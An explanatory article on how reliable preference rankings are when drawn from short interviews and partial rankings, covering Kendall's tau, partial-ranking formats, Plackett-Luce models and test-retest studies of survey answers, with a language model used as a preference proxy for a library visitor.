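# How reliable are preference rankings drawn from short interviews and partial rankings?

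## Ordinal preferences, partial rankings and how agreement is measured

A preference ranking lists options in the order a person prefers them, best first. Marketers collect them for products, pollsters for policies, and AI developers for their systems' answers. Hardly anyone will carefully rank more than a handful of options, so researchers tend to collect a few judgments from each person and infer the rest of the ranking.

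Suppose a public library is weighing fifty possible improvements, such as longer hours, more desks or a quieter children's corner. An interviewer spends ten minutes talking with one regular visitor about how she uses the building, then gives the transcript to a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and answer questions) and asks it to rank all fifty improvements as she would. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, so at five seconds a pair the visitor would need about an hour and forty minutes to compare them all herself. In ten minutes of talk she may have touched on only eight options, which leaves the model to guess the rest. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an AI agent talks with a user, searches the available items and returns a fixed number of them, ranked by how well they match that user's preferences.

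The list of fifty can be wrong because the model predicted the visitor's preferences incorrectly, and it can also be unreliable because the visitor had no firm order of preference.

### Kinds of preference and kinds of ranking

An *ordinal preference* is an order of options from more to less preferred, with no claim about how much more. A *cardinal preference* adds the distances between options, so longer hours might matter to the visitor twice as much as desks, or only slightly more. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference with a web search, where one can ask a worker either which of two images better fits the query or for a relevance score for each image. They prove that the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate under both methods as answers accumulate, apart from a constant factor, even though a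 choice between two images carries at most one bit of information. Which method is better therefore depends on which question people answer with less noise.

A *full ranking* places every option above or below every other. A *partial ranking* leaves some pairs unordered, such as a top three, a ranking of eight items out of fifty, or a list with ties. The smallest unit of either is the *pairwise judgement*, a choice between two options.

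Statisticians often treat a pairwise judgement as a noisy measurement of hidden values. In the models that Shah and colleagues study, each option has a quality *w*, and the chance that a person picks option *j* over option *k* depends only on the gap between their qualities relative to the amount of noise. In the best-known version, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, that chance is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). If longer hours beat extra desks by one unit, the visitor picks longer hours 73% of the time. If the gap is a tenth of a unit, she picks them 52% of the time. So options close in quality can easily swap places in a ranking, even when the person has definite underlying values.

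Preferences can also be stated or revealed. A *stated preference* is what people report when their answer has no consequences, while a *revealed preference* is what they choose when they have to live with the choice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reviews the multiple price list, a standard way to collect stated preferences. People see rows of paired gambles and mark whether they would take the safer or the riskier one in each row. The gambles are hypothetical, and the order and range of the rows may influence the answers. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of what AI models prefer, measures revealed preferences by having each model pick one of two tasks and then carry it out.

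The language model's list of fifty belongs to neither kind, because the visitor never stated most of it and never acted on it. The language model here serves as a *preference proxy*, a model or rule that predicts a person's preferences and that others consult in the person's place. A proxy can be as simple as the rule "Put whatever most visitors want at the top."

### Repeatability, internal consistency and validity

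People call a ranking "reliable" when they may mean any of several things, and each can fail while the others hold.

*Repeatability* is how closely a person's answers match when they are asked the same question again. Suppose a canteen asks a man to rank five dishes by what he would like to eat right now. On a freezing Monday he puts soup first and salad last, and on a hot Thursday he reverses the whole order. Neither list contains a contradiction, and each is correct about his appetite that day, but the canteen could not use Monday's list to plan Thursday's lunch.

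*Internal consistency* is how far one person's pairwise judgements fit into a single order without cycles. Suppose a woman compares three flats, two at a time, and always takes the one that wins on more counts. The first is the cheapest, middling in size and farthest from work. The second is middling in price, the smallest and the closest. The third is the dearest, the largest and middling in distance. She takes the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. She would make the same choices next month, and in each pair she really would sign for the flat she names, yet no ranking of the three can hold all her answers. (Such cycles need a test of their own, since a person who fills in a ranked list has no way to express one.)

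*Validity* is how far an answer reflects the preference it is meant to measure, which is separate from how stable the answer is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example from the rating of AI responses. Developers ask people which responses are "helpful". One rater takes the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, a third actionable. The first rater may give the same scores every time, in an order free of cycles. But if the developers wanted to know which response would comfort someone in distress, those scores don't measure it, however consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking the rater again won't expose the mistake, because the answers express a real preference, but for informative responses. Finding the mistake requires another method, such as asking raters how they understand the word.

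### Kendall's tau

To check a proxy, a researcher needs a measure of how closely two rankings agree. The usual one comes from the statistician Maurice Kendall. Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient for two rankings of the same objects that is easy to calculate and has a natural meaning. The method, as Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, explains it, is to break each ranking into its pairs and compare them. A ranking of N objects contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. A pair is *concordant* if both rankings put the same member first and *discordant* if they don't. Then

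tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

Identical rankings score 1, exact reversals score −1, and a random order scores 0 on average.

Suppose a person orders five options A B C D E, and a proxy predicts B A D C E. Of the ten pairs, the two rankings disagree on A against B and C against D, and agree on the other eight. Tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. *Pairwise agreement*, the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree, is 8/10 = 0.8.

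Either number gives the other. If a share *p* of the pairs is concordant and there are no ties, the discordant share is 1 − *p*, so tau = *p* − (1 − *p*), or

tau = 2 × agreement − 1.

Agreement of 0.5, the level expected from guessing, converts to a tau of 0. Agreement of 0.75 converts to 0.5, and 0.9 to 0.8. The conversion matters when comparing studies, because one may report "80% agreement" and another "a tau of 0.6" for the same result. On the library's fifty improvements, either figure would mean that the model ordered 245 of the 1,225 pairs incorrectly. The conversion fails for lists with ties, because a tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant, so researchers use adjusted versions of the coefficient for those lists.

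The number of options changes how a score should be read. van Doorn, Westfall and Lee (2021), in *Using the weighted Kendall Distance to analyze rank data in psychology*, work through two people's rankings of four soft drinks. One ranks them Coke, Pepsi, Fanta, Sprite and the other Pepsi, Coke, Sprite, Fanta. As in the five-letter example, two swaps of neighbours turn one list into the other. Four drinks make only six pairs, though, so agreement is 4/6 and tau only 0.33. (The raw count of discordant pairs, here 2, is the *Kendall distance*, and some authors use the letter τ for that count.)

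High scores are also more likely to occur by chance when the list is short, which is why Kendall's paper gave the distribution of the coefficient over all possible rankings. Five options have 120 possible orders, and 14 of those score 0.6 or better against any given one. A proxy that ordered the options at random would therefore do at least as well as the proxy above about 12% of the time. With fifty options, the scores of random orders have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, and chance would almost never produce a 0.6. One person's ranking of five items is weak evidence about a proxy, so a researcher who can get only five items from each person needs many people.

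Tau treats every pair alike. A swap at the very top costs the same as a swap at the bottom, which is often not how people will use the list. If the library can afford one improvement, it needs to know the visitor's first choice and has little interest in whether she would put new carpet 38th or 39th. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the proxy's first choice is also the person's. It can part company with tau in both directions, as three possible predictions for the person who orders A B C D E show:

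| Proxy's order | Discordant pairs | Pairwise agreement | Tau | Favourite correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B A D C E | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | no |
| A C B E D | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | yes |
| A E D C B | 6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | yes |

The last proxy ranks the favourite first but reverses the order of everything below it. Top-1 accuracy also differs from pairwise agreement in what chance alone would produce. A random guess picks the favourite one time in five with five options and one time in fifty with fifty, while random pairwise agreement stays at one half. A compromise is to weight the pairs by position. In one scheme that van Doorn and colleagues describe, the step between first and second place has a weight of 0.189 and the step between third and fourth has a weight of 0.063, a third as much. Choosing the weights requires a judgement about what the ranking is for, which can't be derived from the data.

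### Whether there was an order to find

All of these calculations treat the person's own ranking as the standard to match. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse gave a reason for caution about this. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years, and many people's answers changed sides. Answers were least stable on a question about government and private enterprise in fields such as housing and electric power. They fitted almost perfectly a model in which some respondents held a fixed opinion and the rest answered as if flipping a coin. Converse concluded, in words quoted by Zaller and Feldman (1992), that large parts of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that political elites had long fought over.

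Answers without an opinion behind them are called *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A ranking task makes this easy, because someone who has agreed to rank fifty improvements has to place each one, such as a self-service printer, even if she has never thought about it.

In *The construction of preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) described a less drastic possibility, that people do arrive at a preference but build it while answering. He reviewed experiments in which equivalent ways of asking produced different rankings. In one, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, people saw two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average,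 and people chose them about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

A pan balance and a sliding scale rank two objects by weight in the same order. In economic theory, preferences should also keep the same order however they are measured, a principle called procedure invariance, but the casino players' answers violated it. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected an artefact and tried to discredit the finding in experiments with real incentives and controls for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, because a price is an amount of money, people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely, but when they choose, they give more weight to the odds. Reversals also occur outside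 gambling. When asked to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% of respondents took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied that choice.

Slovic writes that people do not read their preferences off a "master list" when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments, though somebody's favourite soft drink may well be on such a list. Two later groups of experimenters also made preference reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that a ten-minute interview lacks. If a library visitor talks freely about her afternoons there and later ranks eight improvements on a form, the two tasks may bring different considerations to mind,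 and a proxy that interprets the interview correctly can still get her ranking wrong.

The rival view is that respondents had steady preferences and the questions measured them badly. *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) presents a model in which a vague question lets a person with one steady opinion give several different answers. When Achen estimated this vagueness and allowed for it in Converse's data, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. The dispute is partly about whether the noise is spread evenly across people. Converse had found that respondents who brought up an issue unprompted answered questions about it much more steadily than others did, which is hard to explain if vague questions are the only cause. Achen found only slight differences in how well various groups understood the questions.

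Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, strengthened Achen's side by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as government's role in the economy, which removed much of the error. This is a good argument against the idea that most voters have no real opinions, because if people answered at random, an average of many answers would distinguish one person from another no better than a single answer does. The result gives less support to rankings, which consist of comparisons between particular items. A person can consistently favour a larger role for government and still have no settled view on which of two housing schemes should come first.

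Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both explanations as the main one. They found that, on average, 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again in the same survey, and that better wording barely lowered the figure. They attribute much of the instability to randomness in people themselves. In one of their tests, respondents learned that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one and then voted for four separate offices. Picking A every time was the best policy, but 45% did not do so. Some of them may have split their votes as a deliberate hedge rather than at random. Still, the result is hard to explain by wording alone, since the respondents had just read which candidate was more likely to be better.

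Each explanation calls for a different treatment of the data. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously and improve how they ask about them, fix faulty questions, and treat the remaining answers as real preferences. Sorting answers this way requires repeating questions, varying their wording or changing the order of presentation. The library has only one interview and one list, which is too little to tell whether the visitor's 20th place reflects an opinion she held before the interview.

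## What a partial ranking records and what it leaves out

In her ten-minute interview, the library visitor talked about eight of the fifty improvements. Suppose she also made clear how she would order them. If she had first read the whole list and picked those eight as her favourites, each would also rank above the other 42, and the interviewer would know her preference in 364 of the 1,225 pairs. If the eight just happened to come up, the interviewer would know only her preferences in the 28 pairs among them, because the visitor might love an improvement she didn't mention. The ranked list is the same in both cases, so a researcher has to record how it came about as well as what is in it.

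### How many pairs each format orders

Mathematicians write the number of pairs among n items, n(n − 1)/2, as C(n,2). In a *top-k list*, a person looks at all n items and ranks her k favourites. Only the pairs among the n − k unlisted items stay open, so the list orders C(n,2) − C(n−k,2) pairs. In a *ranked subset*, she ranks m items that came up in some other way, usually because the researcher picked them, and only the pairs among those m get an order. For the fifty improvements, the common formats compare as follows:

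| Format | What the person does | Pairs ordered | Example with fifty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k list | ranks her k favourites out of all n | C(n,2) − C(n−k,2) | top eight: 364 |
| Ranked subset | ranks m given items | C(m,2) | eight items: 28 |
| Ranking with ties | sorts all n items into levels | C(n,2) minus the pairs inside each level | five levels of ten: 1,000 |
| Approval | ticks t items without ordering them | t(n − t) | eight ticks: 336 |
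| Approval, then ranking | ticks t items and ranks those | same as a top-t list | eight ticks: 364 |
| Best-worst choice | names the best and worst of m items | 2m − 3 | one set of four: 5 |

Asking a person to approve items and then rank the approved ones gives the same record as a top-k list, except that the person chooses the list's length. Ticking eight of 50 improvements orders 336 pairs, and ranking the eight adds only 28. But those 28 matter most to a library that can afford only one or two improvements, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to a format's usefulness.

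In *best-worst scaling*, people pick the best and worst items from each of many small sets. If a person sees A, B, C and D and names A as best and D as worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. That orders every pair except B and C, or five of the six. Showing each of the fifty improvements in four different sets of four would take fifty sets, which would order at most 250 pairs directly. Researchers fill in the rest with a statistical model or by chaining answers together. For example, if longer hours beat desks in one set and desks beat carpet in another, longer hours should beat carpet.

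Chaining also works for ranked subsets, as long as they overlap. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024) used overlapping subsets to order 36 countries by population, 36 films by box-office takings and 36 paintings by auction price. Each of their 432 crowdworkers saw five items at a time, so even a full ranking of the five ordered only 10 of the 630 pairs. Some questions asked only for the top item or an unordered top three. Workers also predicted how other people would answer. Using these predictions, Hosseini and colleagues recovered the true orders better than standard voting rules did, even when workers only ticked items without ranking them. It made sense to join one worker's five items to another's because the questions had correct answers. Preferences don't, so joining the library visitor's eight improvements to another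 visitor's eight could produce a ranking that neither of them holds.

### Why a pair may have no order

Suppose the visitor's answers leave new carpet and a self-service printer unordered. She may be indifferent, having considered both and found that she likes them equally. She may have no formed preference, perhaps because she has never thought about either. Or she may prefer the printer but have stopped ranking before she reached it, to save effort, which is one reason people leave most of a fifty-item list unsorted.

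Anyone checking a proxy needs to know why she left the items unranked. If she prefers the printer to carpet but was saving effort, a proxy that puts carpet first is wrong, and her partial ranking won't show the mistake. If she is indifferent, either order would serve her equally well. If she hasn't formed a preference, the proxy can't yet be right or wrong about it.

Making her choose would help only partly. If she had been saving effort, she would pick the printer, and would probably pick it again next week. If she were indifferent or had no formed preference, her answer could change each time, so forcing a choice wouldn't distinguish those two cases. Two tests that ordinary ranking forms leave out could help tell them apart. One is to make an option slightly better, for example by adding a month of free printing. Someone who likes both equally should then choose the improved option, while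 someone without a formed preference may be as unsure as before. The other is to let her postpone the choice for a small fee, which an indifferent person has no reason to pay.

*Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) analyses a survey in which physicians ranked eight kinds of life support, such as antibiotics, dialysis and mechanical ventilation, by how likely they would be to withdraw them. The form allowed equal ranks, and 203 of the 413 usable answers contained some. Physicians could also tick one box if they would withdraw none of the eight, or another if they found all eight equally easy or difficult to withdraw. Allison and Christakis counted a tick in either box as an eight-way tie. A physician who would withdraw nothing may still find some treatments harder to withdraw than others, and the tie leaves out any such difference.

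A physician who gave two treatments the same rank might have had an order that the form failed to capture, or no order at all. For the smaller ties, the researchers assumed a hidden order because the alternative did not fit their statistical model. That was a reasonable way to get an estimate, but nothing in the physicians' answers supported one reading over the other.

### Ranking as repeated choice

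The model that Allison and Christakis used, usually called the *Plackett-Luce model*, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The manual for the statistics program Stata also lists the names "exploded logit" and "rank-ordered logistic regression". Each item has a positive number called its *worth*. A person picks the best item from the full set, then the best of the rest, and continues until one is left. At each step, the chance of picking an item is its worth divided by the total worth of the items still available.

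Suppose A, B, C and D have worths of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The chance of picking A first is 4/10. The remaining worths add up to 6, so the chance of picking B next is 3/6, and the chance of then picking C over D is 2/3. The probability of the full order is

P(A B C D) = 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133.

A top-two list stops after the second choice, so A B has a probability of 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.2. This equals the combined probability of the two full orders that begin with A B, which are A B C D (0.133) and A B D C (0.067). The probability of any partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of the full orders that fit it.

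A best-worst answer that names A as best and D as worst fits two full orders, A B C D and A C B D, with a combined probability of 0.233. A list that puts A first, ties B with C and puts D last fits the same two orders, so it has the same probability under Allison and Christakis's reading of ties. The model therefore gives the same result whether the researcher never asked about B and C or the person declined to separate them.

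With only two items, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, and A beats B with probability 4/7. The odds of A over B stay at 4 to 3 whatever else is on the list. This assumption is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it fails most obviously for near-duplicates. Suppose half of a library's visitors prefer longer hours and half prefer more desks. If the library adds "more desks upstairs" with the same worth as the other two, the model predicts that each option will get a third of first choices, although the visitors who wanted longer hours presumably still want them.

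Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, tested the assumption with 2,837 people, who judged invented candidates for the US House of Representatives. Some chose between two candidates at a time, while others ranked four or six. Among those who had chosen between two, about 13% reversed their choice when they saw a pair again. When the pair reappeared with a third candidate and people ranked all three, about 19% reversed the order of the original two. Adding a candidate, or switching from choosing to ranking, evidently changed some answers, but reversals were about two-thirds as common without either change.

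The probability of a ranking also depends on whether people choose from the best item down or reject from the worst item up. If they reject from the worst up, with the chance of rejection proportional to one divided by the item's worth, the order A B C D has a probability of 0.127 instead of 0.133. The gap is small here, but half of the answers in best-worst scaling are rejections, so a researcher who puts all the answers into one model has to assume that people reject items on the same grounds as they choose them.

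### Whether lower ranks are noisier

This model treats a ranking of five options as four choices, which makes rankings attractive to researchers with few respondents. The marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin (1982) developed a procedure for using the extra choices. If the model is right, first choices alone should give the same estimates as all four choices together, apart from sampling error. The estimates often differ, though, and tend to shrink towards zero as more of the lower ranks are included, as Hausman and Ruud (1987) observed in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*. Estimates closer to zero mean that choices look more random. The usual explanation is that people know their favourites but find the lower options harder to order, or care less about their order.

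Hausman and Ruud handled this by giving each rank its own scale, a number that measures how strongly the worths influence the choice at that rank. A scale of *s* raises each worth to the power *s*, so a scale of 1 leaves the model unchanged and a scale of 0 makes the choice a pure guess. In the four-item example, a scale of 0.5 at the second choice lowers the chance of picking B from 0.5 to 0.42. Lower ranks still contribute to the estimate, but differences between items count for less there. A blunter remedy is to drop the lower ranks if a test shows that they don't fit the same estimates as the top ones.

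Failing that test doesn't prove that people ranked carelessly. Allison and Christakis compared estimates from the physicians' top four ranks with estimates from the rest and found differences far too large to be chance. Noisier choices should have pulled the estimates from the lower ranks towards zero, but these were spread almost as widely, with a standard deviation of 0.77 against 0.81 for the top four. Allison and Christakis advised keeping lower ranks in such cases, because dropping them can waste a lot of information.

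They also found that differences between people can look like a change between early and late ranks. For example, 100 visitors might all be sure of their preferences. Eighty put longer hours first and split evenly between desks and carpet for second, while the other twenty put desks first. Desks then beat carpet 20 to 0 among first choices, but the two tie 40 to 40 among the second choices of the eighty. A model with one set of worths for everybody would make those second choices look noisy, even though no visitor was guessing.

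Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the same symptom can appear without such groups. They simulated people who ranked three options perfectly according to their own values. These values varied randomly across people, following a normal distribution instead of the slightly different one the model assumes. With 500 simulated people per sample, the usual test wrongly detected inconsistent ranking in 78% of samples, instead of the expected 5%. The estimated scale for the second choice averaged 0.67, although the simulated people made their second choices as carefully as their first.

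This gives less reason to blame respondents, but the lower ranks can still mislead, since researchers rarely know the right distribution either. In one of Yan and Yoo's worked examples, the least popular option was truly the favourite of 6.7% of people. An estimate from first choices alone reproduced that share, while one from full rankings put it at 9.3%. A researcher who wants to know people's favourites may therefore do better to ignore the rest of their rankings, even if every rank is accurate.

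The drawback of dropping ranks is that estimates from less data vary more from sample to sample. In the simulations with normally distributed values, the most popular option had a true value of 2.22. The averages and spreads that Yan and Yoo report imply these typical errors (root mean square) for that value:

| People in the sample | First choices only | Full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
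| 500 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

With 100 people, the full rankings gave better estimates than first choices alone, despite their bias, because the estimates varied less. With 500, the bias mattered more and first choices were better. For the second option, full rankings were better at both sample sizes. Discarding lower ranks is therefore most likely to help when the sample is large, the researcher is interested in the top of the list, and the lower ranks clearly distort the estimates. With only a few dozen respondents, discarding them will usually make the estimates worse.

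Lower ranks can also contain information that a first choice lacks. Participants in Robinson and colleagues' experiment rated each candidate from 0 to 100 as well. The correlation between a participant's ranks and ratings was 0.47 for those who chose between two candidates, 0.60 for those who ranked four and 0.65 for those who ranked six. With only the first choices included, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.47 in all three groups. The middle ranks therefore reflected real differences in how much people liked the candidates.

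### Time, cost and repeatability

A common argument for partial rankings is that they take respondents less effort. Lam (2011), in *Reliability and Rankings*, recommends having people look at all the options but rank only some, arguing that a lighter task may keep them motivated and improve the data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, timed 408 crowdworkers as they ranked New York hotels described by guest rating, price and travel times. Ranking a whole set took 5.33 seconds per hotel on average, while ranking the top k out of ten hotels took 32.25 + 1.38k seconds.

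The second formula gives about 34 seconds for naming one favourite out of ten, 36 for ranking the top three and 46 for ranking all ten. The other formula gives 53 seconds for all ten. Most of the time evidently goes on reading about the hotels, so asking for only a top-k list saves little. At the workers' average pay, Zhao and colleagues estimate a cost of about three cents for one favourite, which orders 9 pairs, and five cents for a full ranking, which orders all 45. Judging the 45 pairs separately, at nearly 11 seconds each, would take about eight minutes.

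Zhao and colleagues used an algorithm to select the questions that gave the most information for the money. It rarely selected questions asking for a single favourite out of ten, and one version selected full rankings almost exclusively. However, they simulated the answers with the Plackett-Luce model, which assumes that people choose their eighth place as reliably as their first. If real people tire or stop caring, full rankings are less useful than this result suggests.

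Robinson and colleagues' experiment allowed for that, since real people did the ranking. Compared with choosing between two candidates, the standard errors were 42% smaller when people ranked four and 55% smaller when they ranked six. Rankings took longer, but still gave 32% more precision per minute with four candidates and 42% more with six. They were also less repeatable. When the researchers showed two of the ranked candidates again and asked for a choice, about 22% of answers contradicted the earlier ranking, compared with 13% for repeated choices. Part of that difference may come from switching from ranking to choosing. The gains in precision apply to averages, such as how much a candidate's party matters to voters in general. Random reversals largely cancel out over hundreds of people, but not in a single ranking by one library visitor.

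Best-worst scaling asks only about extremes, which is supposed to avoid the difficulty of ranking middling options. In a preprint on PsyArXiv, Liang, of UNSW Sydney, reports three experiments in which it produced much the same preferences as ranking. It separated middling options better than ranking and had higher test-retest reliability, even when only minutes passed between the two tests. Best-worst surveys usually show each item in several sets, so some of this advantage may come from asking about each item more often.

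Huls, Lancsar and colleagues (2022), in *Two for the price of one*, removed that advantage. They randomly assigned Australian taxpayers to one of three ways of judging policies against obesity. Some named the best policy and then the worst, some named the best and then the second best, and some wrote down a ranking. Every set had three options, so all three methods recorded a full order from the same number of sets. In best-worst scaling, first choices were fairly consistent, but second choices (the "worst" answers) performed worse than those from the other two methods. Ranking did best on how difficult people found the task and which method they preferred. Under all three methods, first and second choices reflected different preferences, which Huls and colleagues regard as a reason for caution about using anything beyond first choices. Best-worst scaling lets people skip ranking the middle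 options, but a set of three has almost no middle, so the result leaves open whether the method helps with fifty options.

In a small study, *A Comparison of Partial and Complete Paired Comparisons in Sociometric Measurement*, Cohen and Van Tassel (1978) compared two ways of asking three- and four-year-olds which classmates they would most like to play with. In the partial version, a child picked classmates from a board of photographs to accept or reject. The ranking depended mostly on the first four accepted and the first four rejected, and the others ended up in the middle largely by default. In the full version, the child compared the photographs two at a time, up to 190 pairs over several days.

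The full version gave more repeatable results over intervals of one to several months. For individual friendships, even a fifth of the pairs nearly always did better than the partial ranking. Comparing that many pairs took six or seven minutes, against three for the partial ranking and roughly half an hour for all the pairs. Cohen and Van Tassel then filmed the children at play to see whether they spent time with the classmates they had ranked highest. The four-year-olds played with one of their top four 10% of the time according to the full version and 8% according to the partial one. For the three-year-olds, the figure was 4% with both. The more repeatable ranking did not predict whom a child played with significantly better in either age group, but with about eight minutes of film per child, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

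## Whether people give the same ranking twice

Survey researchers measure repeatability with a *test-retest* design, in which people answer the same question twice. Suppose the library visitor ranks eight improvements today and again next month, and two pairs of adjacent items have swapped places. Tau between her two lists is (26 − 2)/28 = 0.86. This figure may overstate or understate how firm her preferences are.

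Agreement between a respondent's two rankings overstates their reliability if she remembers her first list and repeats it, perhaps because she wants to seem consistent. It understates their reliability if she has changed her mind for a good reason. For example, she may now come in the evenings because her daughter has started school, and so care more about longer opening hours. Her preferences will hardly have changed after ten minutes, but she may still remember her answers. Waiting a year ensures that she has forgotten them, but allows more time for her life to change.

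People also drop out when the interval is long. If those who return give more stable answers than those who don't, the survey will overstate how stable people's answers are. Jenke and King list three conditions under which the share of changed answers measures random error: nothing relevant has changed, people don't remember the first question, and dropping out is unrelated to stability. In a 1948 study, voters in Elmira, New York, reported their vote choice twice, a month apart. Because Jenke and King could not know how the dropouts would have answered, they could conclude only that between 11% and 33% of people changed their answer.

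### Rankings of health states

*Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* compares how repeatable people's answers are in two tasks that ask them to judge descriptions of ill health. In one task, people rank the descriptions from best to worst. In the other, the *time trade-off*, they say how many years in full health would be worth as much as a longer time in the described state. If ten years with severe back pain are worth seven healthy years to someone, that person's value for the state is 0.7.

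The measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*. It is the share of the variation in a set of answers that comes from lasting differences between the items, here the health states, and not from changes between the two occasions:

intraclass correlation = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between occasions).

It equals 1 if every state gets the same answer both times, and it is near 0 if the second answers have nothing to do with the first. *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* gives these results:

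| Answers compared | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranks | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Time trade-off values | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Ranks implied by those values | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

For the last row, the researcher sorted the states by their trade-off values. Sorting discards the distances between states, as direct ranking does, but it raised the mean only from 0.74 to 0.78. Most of the advantage of direct ranking therefore seems to come from the task itself. People who rank can compare the descriptions with one another. In the trade-off, they compare each state with full health, and when two states have close values, a small change in either value can reverse their order.

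People can guess on many pairs and still produce a mean of 0.90 if many other pairs are easy. Suppose a woman twice ranks five mild, five moderate and five severe conditions. She always puts the mild ones first and the severe ones last, but orders the five within each group at random each time. She is guessing on 30 of the 105 pairs. The intraclass correlation between her two rankings would still average 0.89. Tau would average 0.71, because it counts the pairs whose order changed, regardless of how far the items moved.

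The respondents may well have had finer preferences than she does, but the coefficient alone can't show that they did. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of repeated moral choices, found that answers became less stable as scenarios got harder. The pattern held for every repeated scenario, and participants also agreed less with one another on the scenarios with the least stable answers.

A researcher can therefore raise the repeatability of a ranking by adding a few items that everyone loves or hates. If the library's list includes both "open on Saturdays" and "repaint the bicycle rack", most visitors will order that pair the same way every time, but this is weak evidence of whether they have a settled preference between carpet and a printer. Reporting repeatability separately for items that were close together in the first ranking would be more informative.

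### Answers that change within minutes

Jenke and King avoided long intervals by repeating a question within the same survey. In most of their surveys, people chose between two invented political candidates, each described by a set of attributes such as party, age and education. After a few similar choices between other candidates, they saw the first pair again, usually in reversed order. People have little time to change their minds in a few minutes, and few drop out between the two questions.

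People may repeat an answer because they remember giving it. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), who introduced the design in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, asked respondents to explain their choices in their own words, and none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned having seen a question before. In a test with 106 people, Jenke and King found that those who said they remembered the candidates were no better at recalling which one they had picked than those who said they didn't. Some people may have remembered without saying so, which would have made answers look more stable than they were.

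Jenke and King's average of 23% changed answers comes from 53 surveys. If everyone had tossed a coin both times, the figure would have been 50%. The marketing news site PPC Land reported the result as "roughly 23 percent" and wrote that even a perfectly designed question would get inconsistent answers from about a quarter of people. That is too general. When Jenke and King repeated a question about gender, almost nobody's answer changed. On a seven-point scale about environmental regulation, 53% of answers did. (A move from 4 to 5 on that scale counts as a change, and people who picked points at random would change 86% of the time, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 23%.)

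Attention accounts for some of the changes. People who spent only two seconds on a choice between candidates changed their answer about half the time, as if they were guessing. The rate fell as people took longer, then levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds. People who take longer may be more careful in general, so Jenke and King also assigned time limits at random. About 50% of answers changed with a limit of two seconds and 26% with a limit of six seconds. People who reported being very preoccupied before the survey, for example with money or a relationship, changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who weren't preoccupied at all.

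In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), by contrast, slower answers were not clearly more stable. People repeatedly chose which of two patients should have priority, and gave the same answer 96.1% of the time in the first study and 93.1% in the second. For choices in the second study that took at least nine seconds, the figure was 92.1%. People probably spend longer on harder choices, which would hide any benefit of taking more time. The two results are also consistent if attention helps only until a person has read and understood the question.

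### Whether better wording helps

To test the effect of wording, Jenke and King compared the old versions of four questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, with versions that its designers had improved in 2008. The improvements included adding labels to the answers and splitting up a question that had asked about two things at once. Answers to two of the questions became slightly less stable and answers to the other two somewhat more stable, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

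Each of these four tests had only 106 to 120 respondents, divided between the old and new wording. If about 23% of answers change, the difference between two groups of 55 people has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points. A test this size would not reliably detect a new wording that halved the number of changed answers. Together, the tests make it unlikely that poor wording causes most of the instability, but better wording could still reduce it modestly.

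There is also reason to expect that some improvements in wording will do little to make answers more consistent. Suppose a question about the library mentions "our poor tired students" and this pushes people towards longer hours. Removing the phrase would make the answers less biased, but if it had pushed people equally hard both times, they might contradict themselves just as often without it. Jenke and King did make answers less stable by using phrases such as "Which candidate do you not dislike the most?", but they had never seen a real survey question that confusing.

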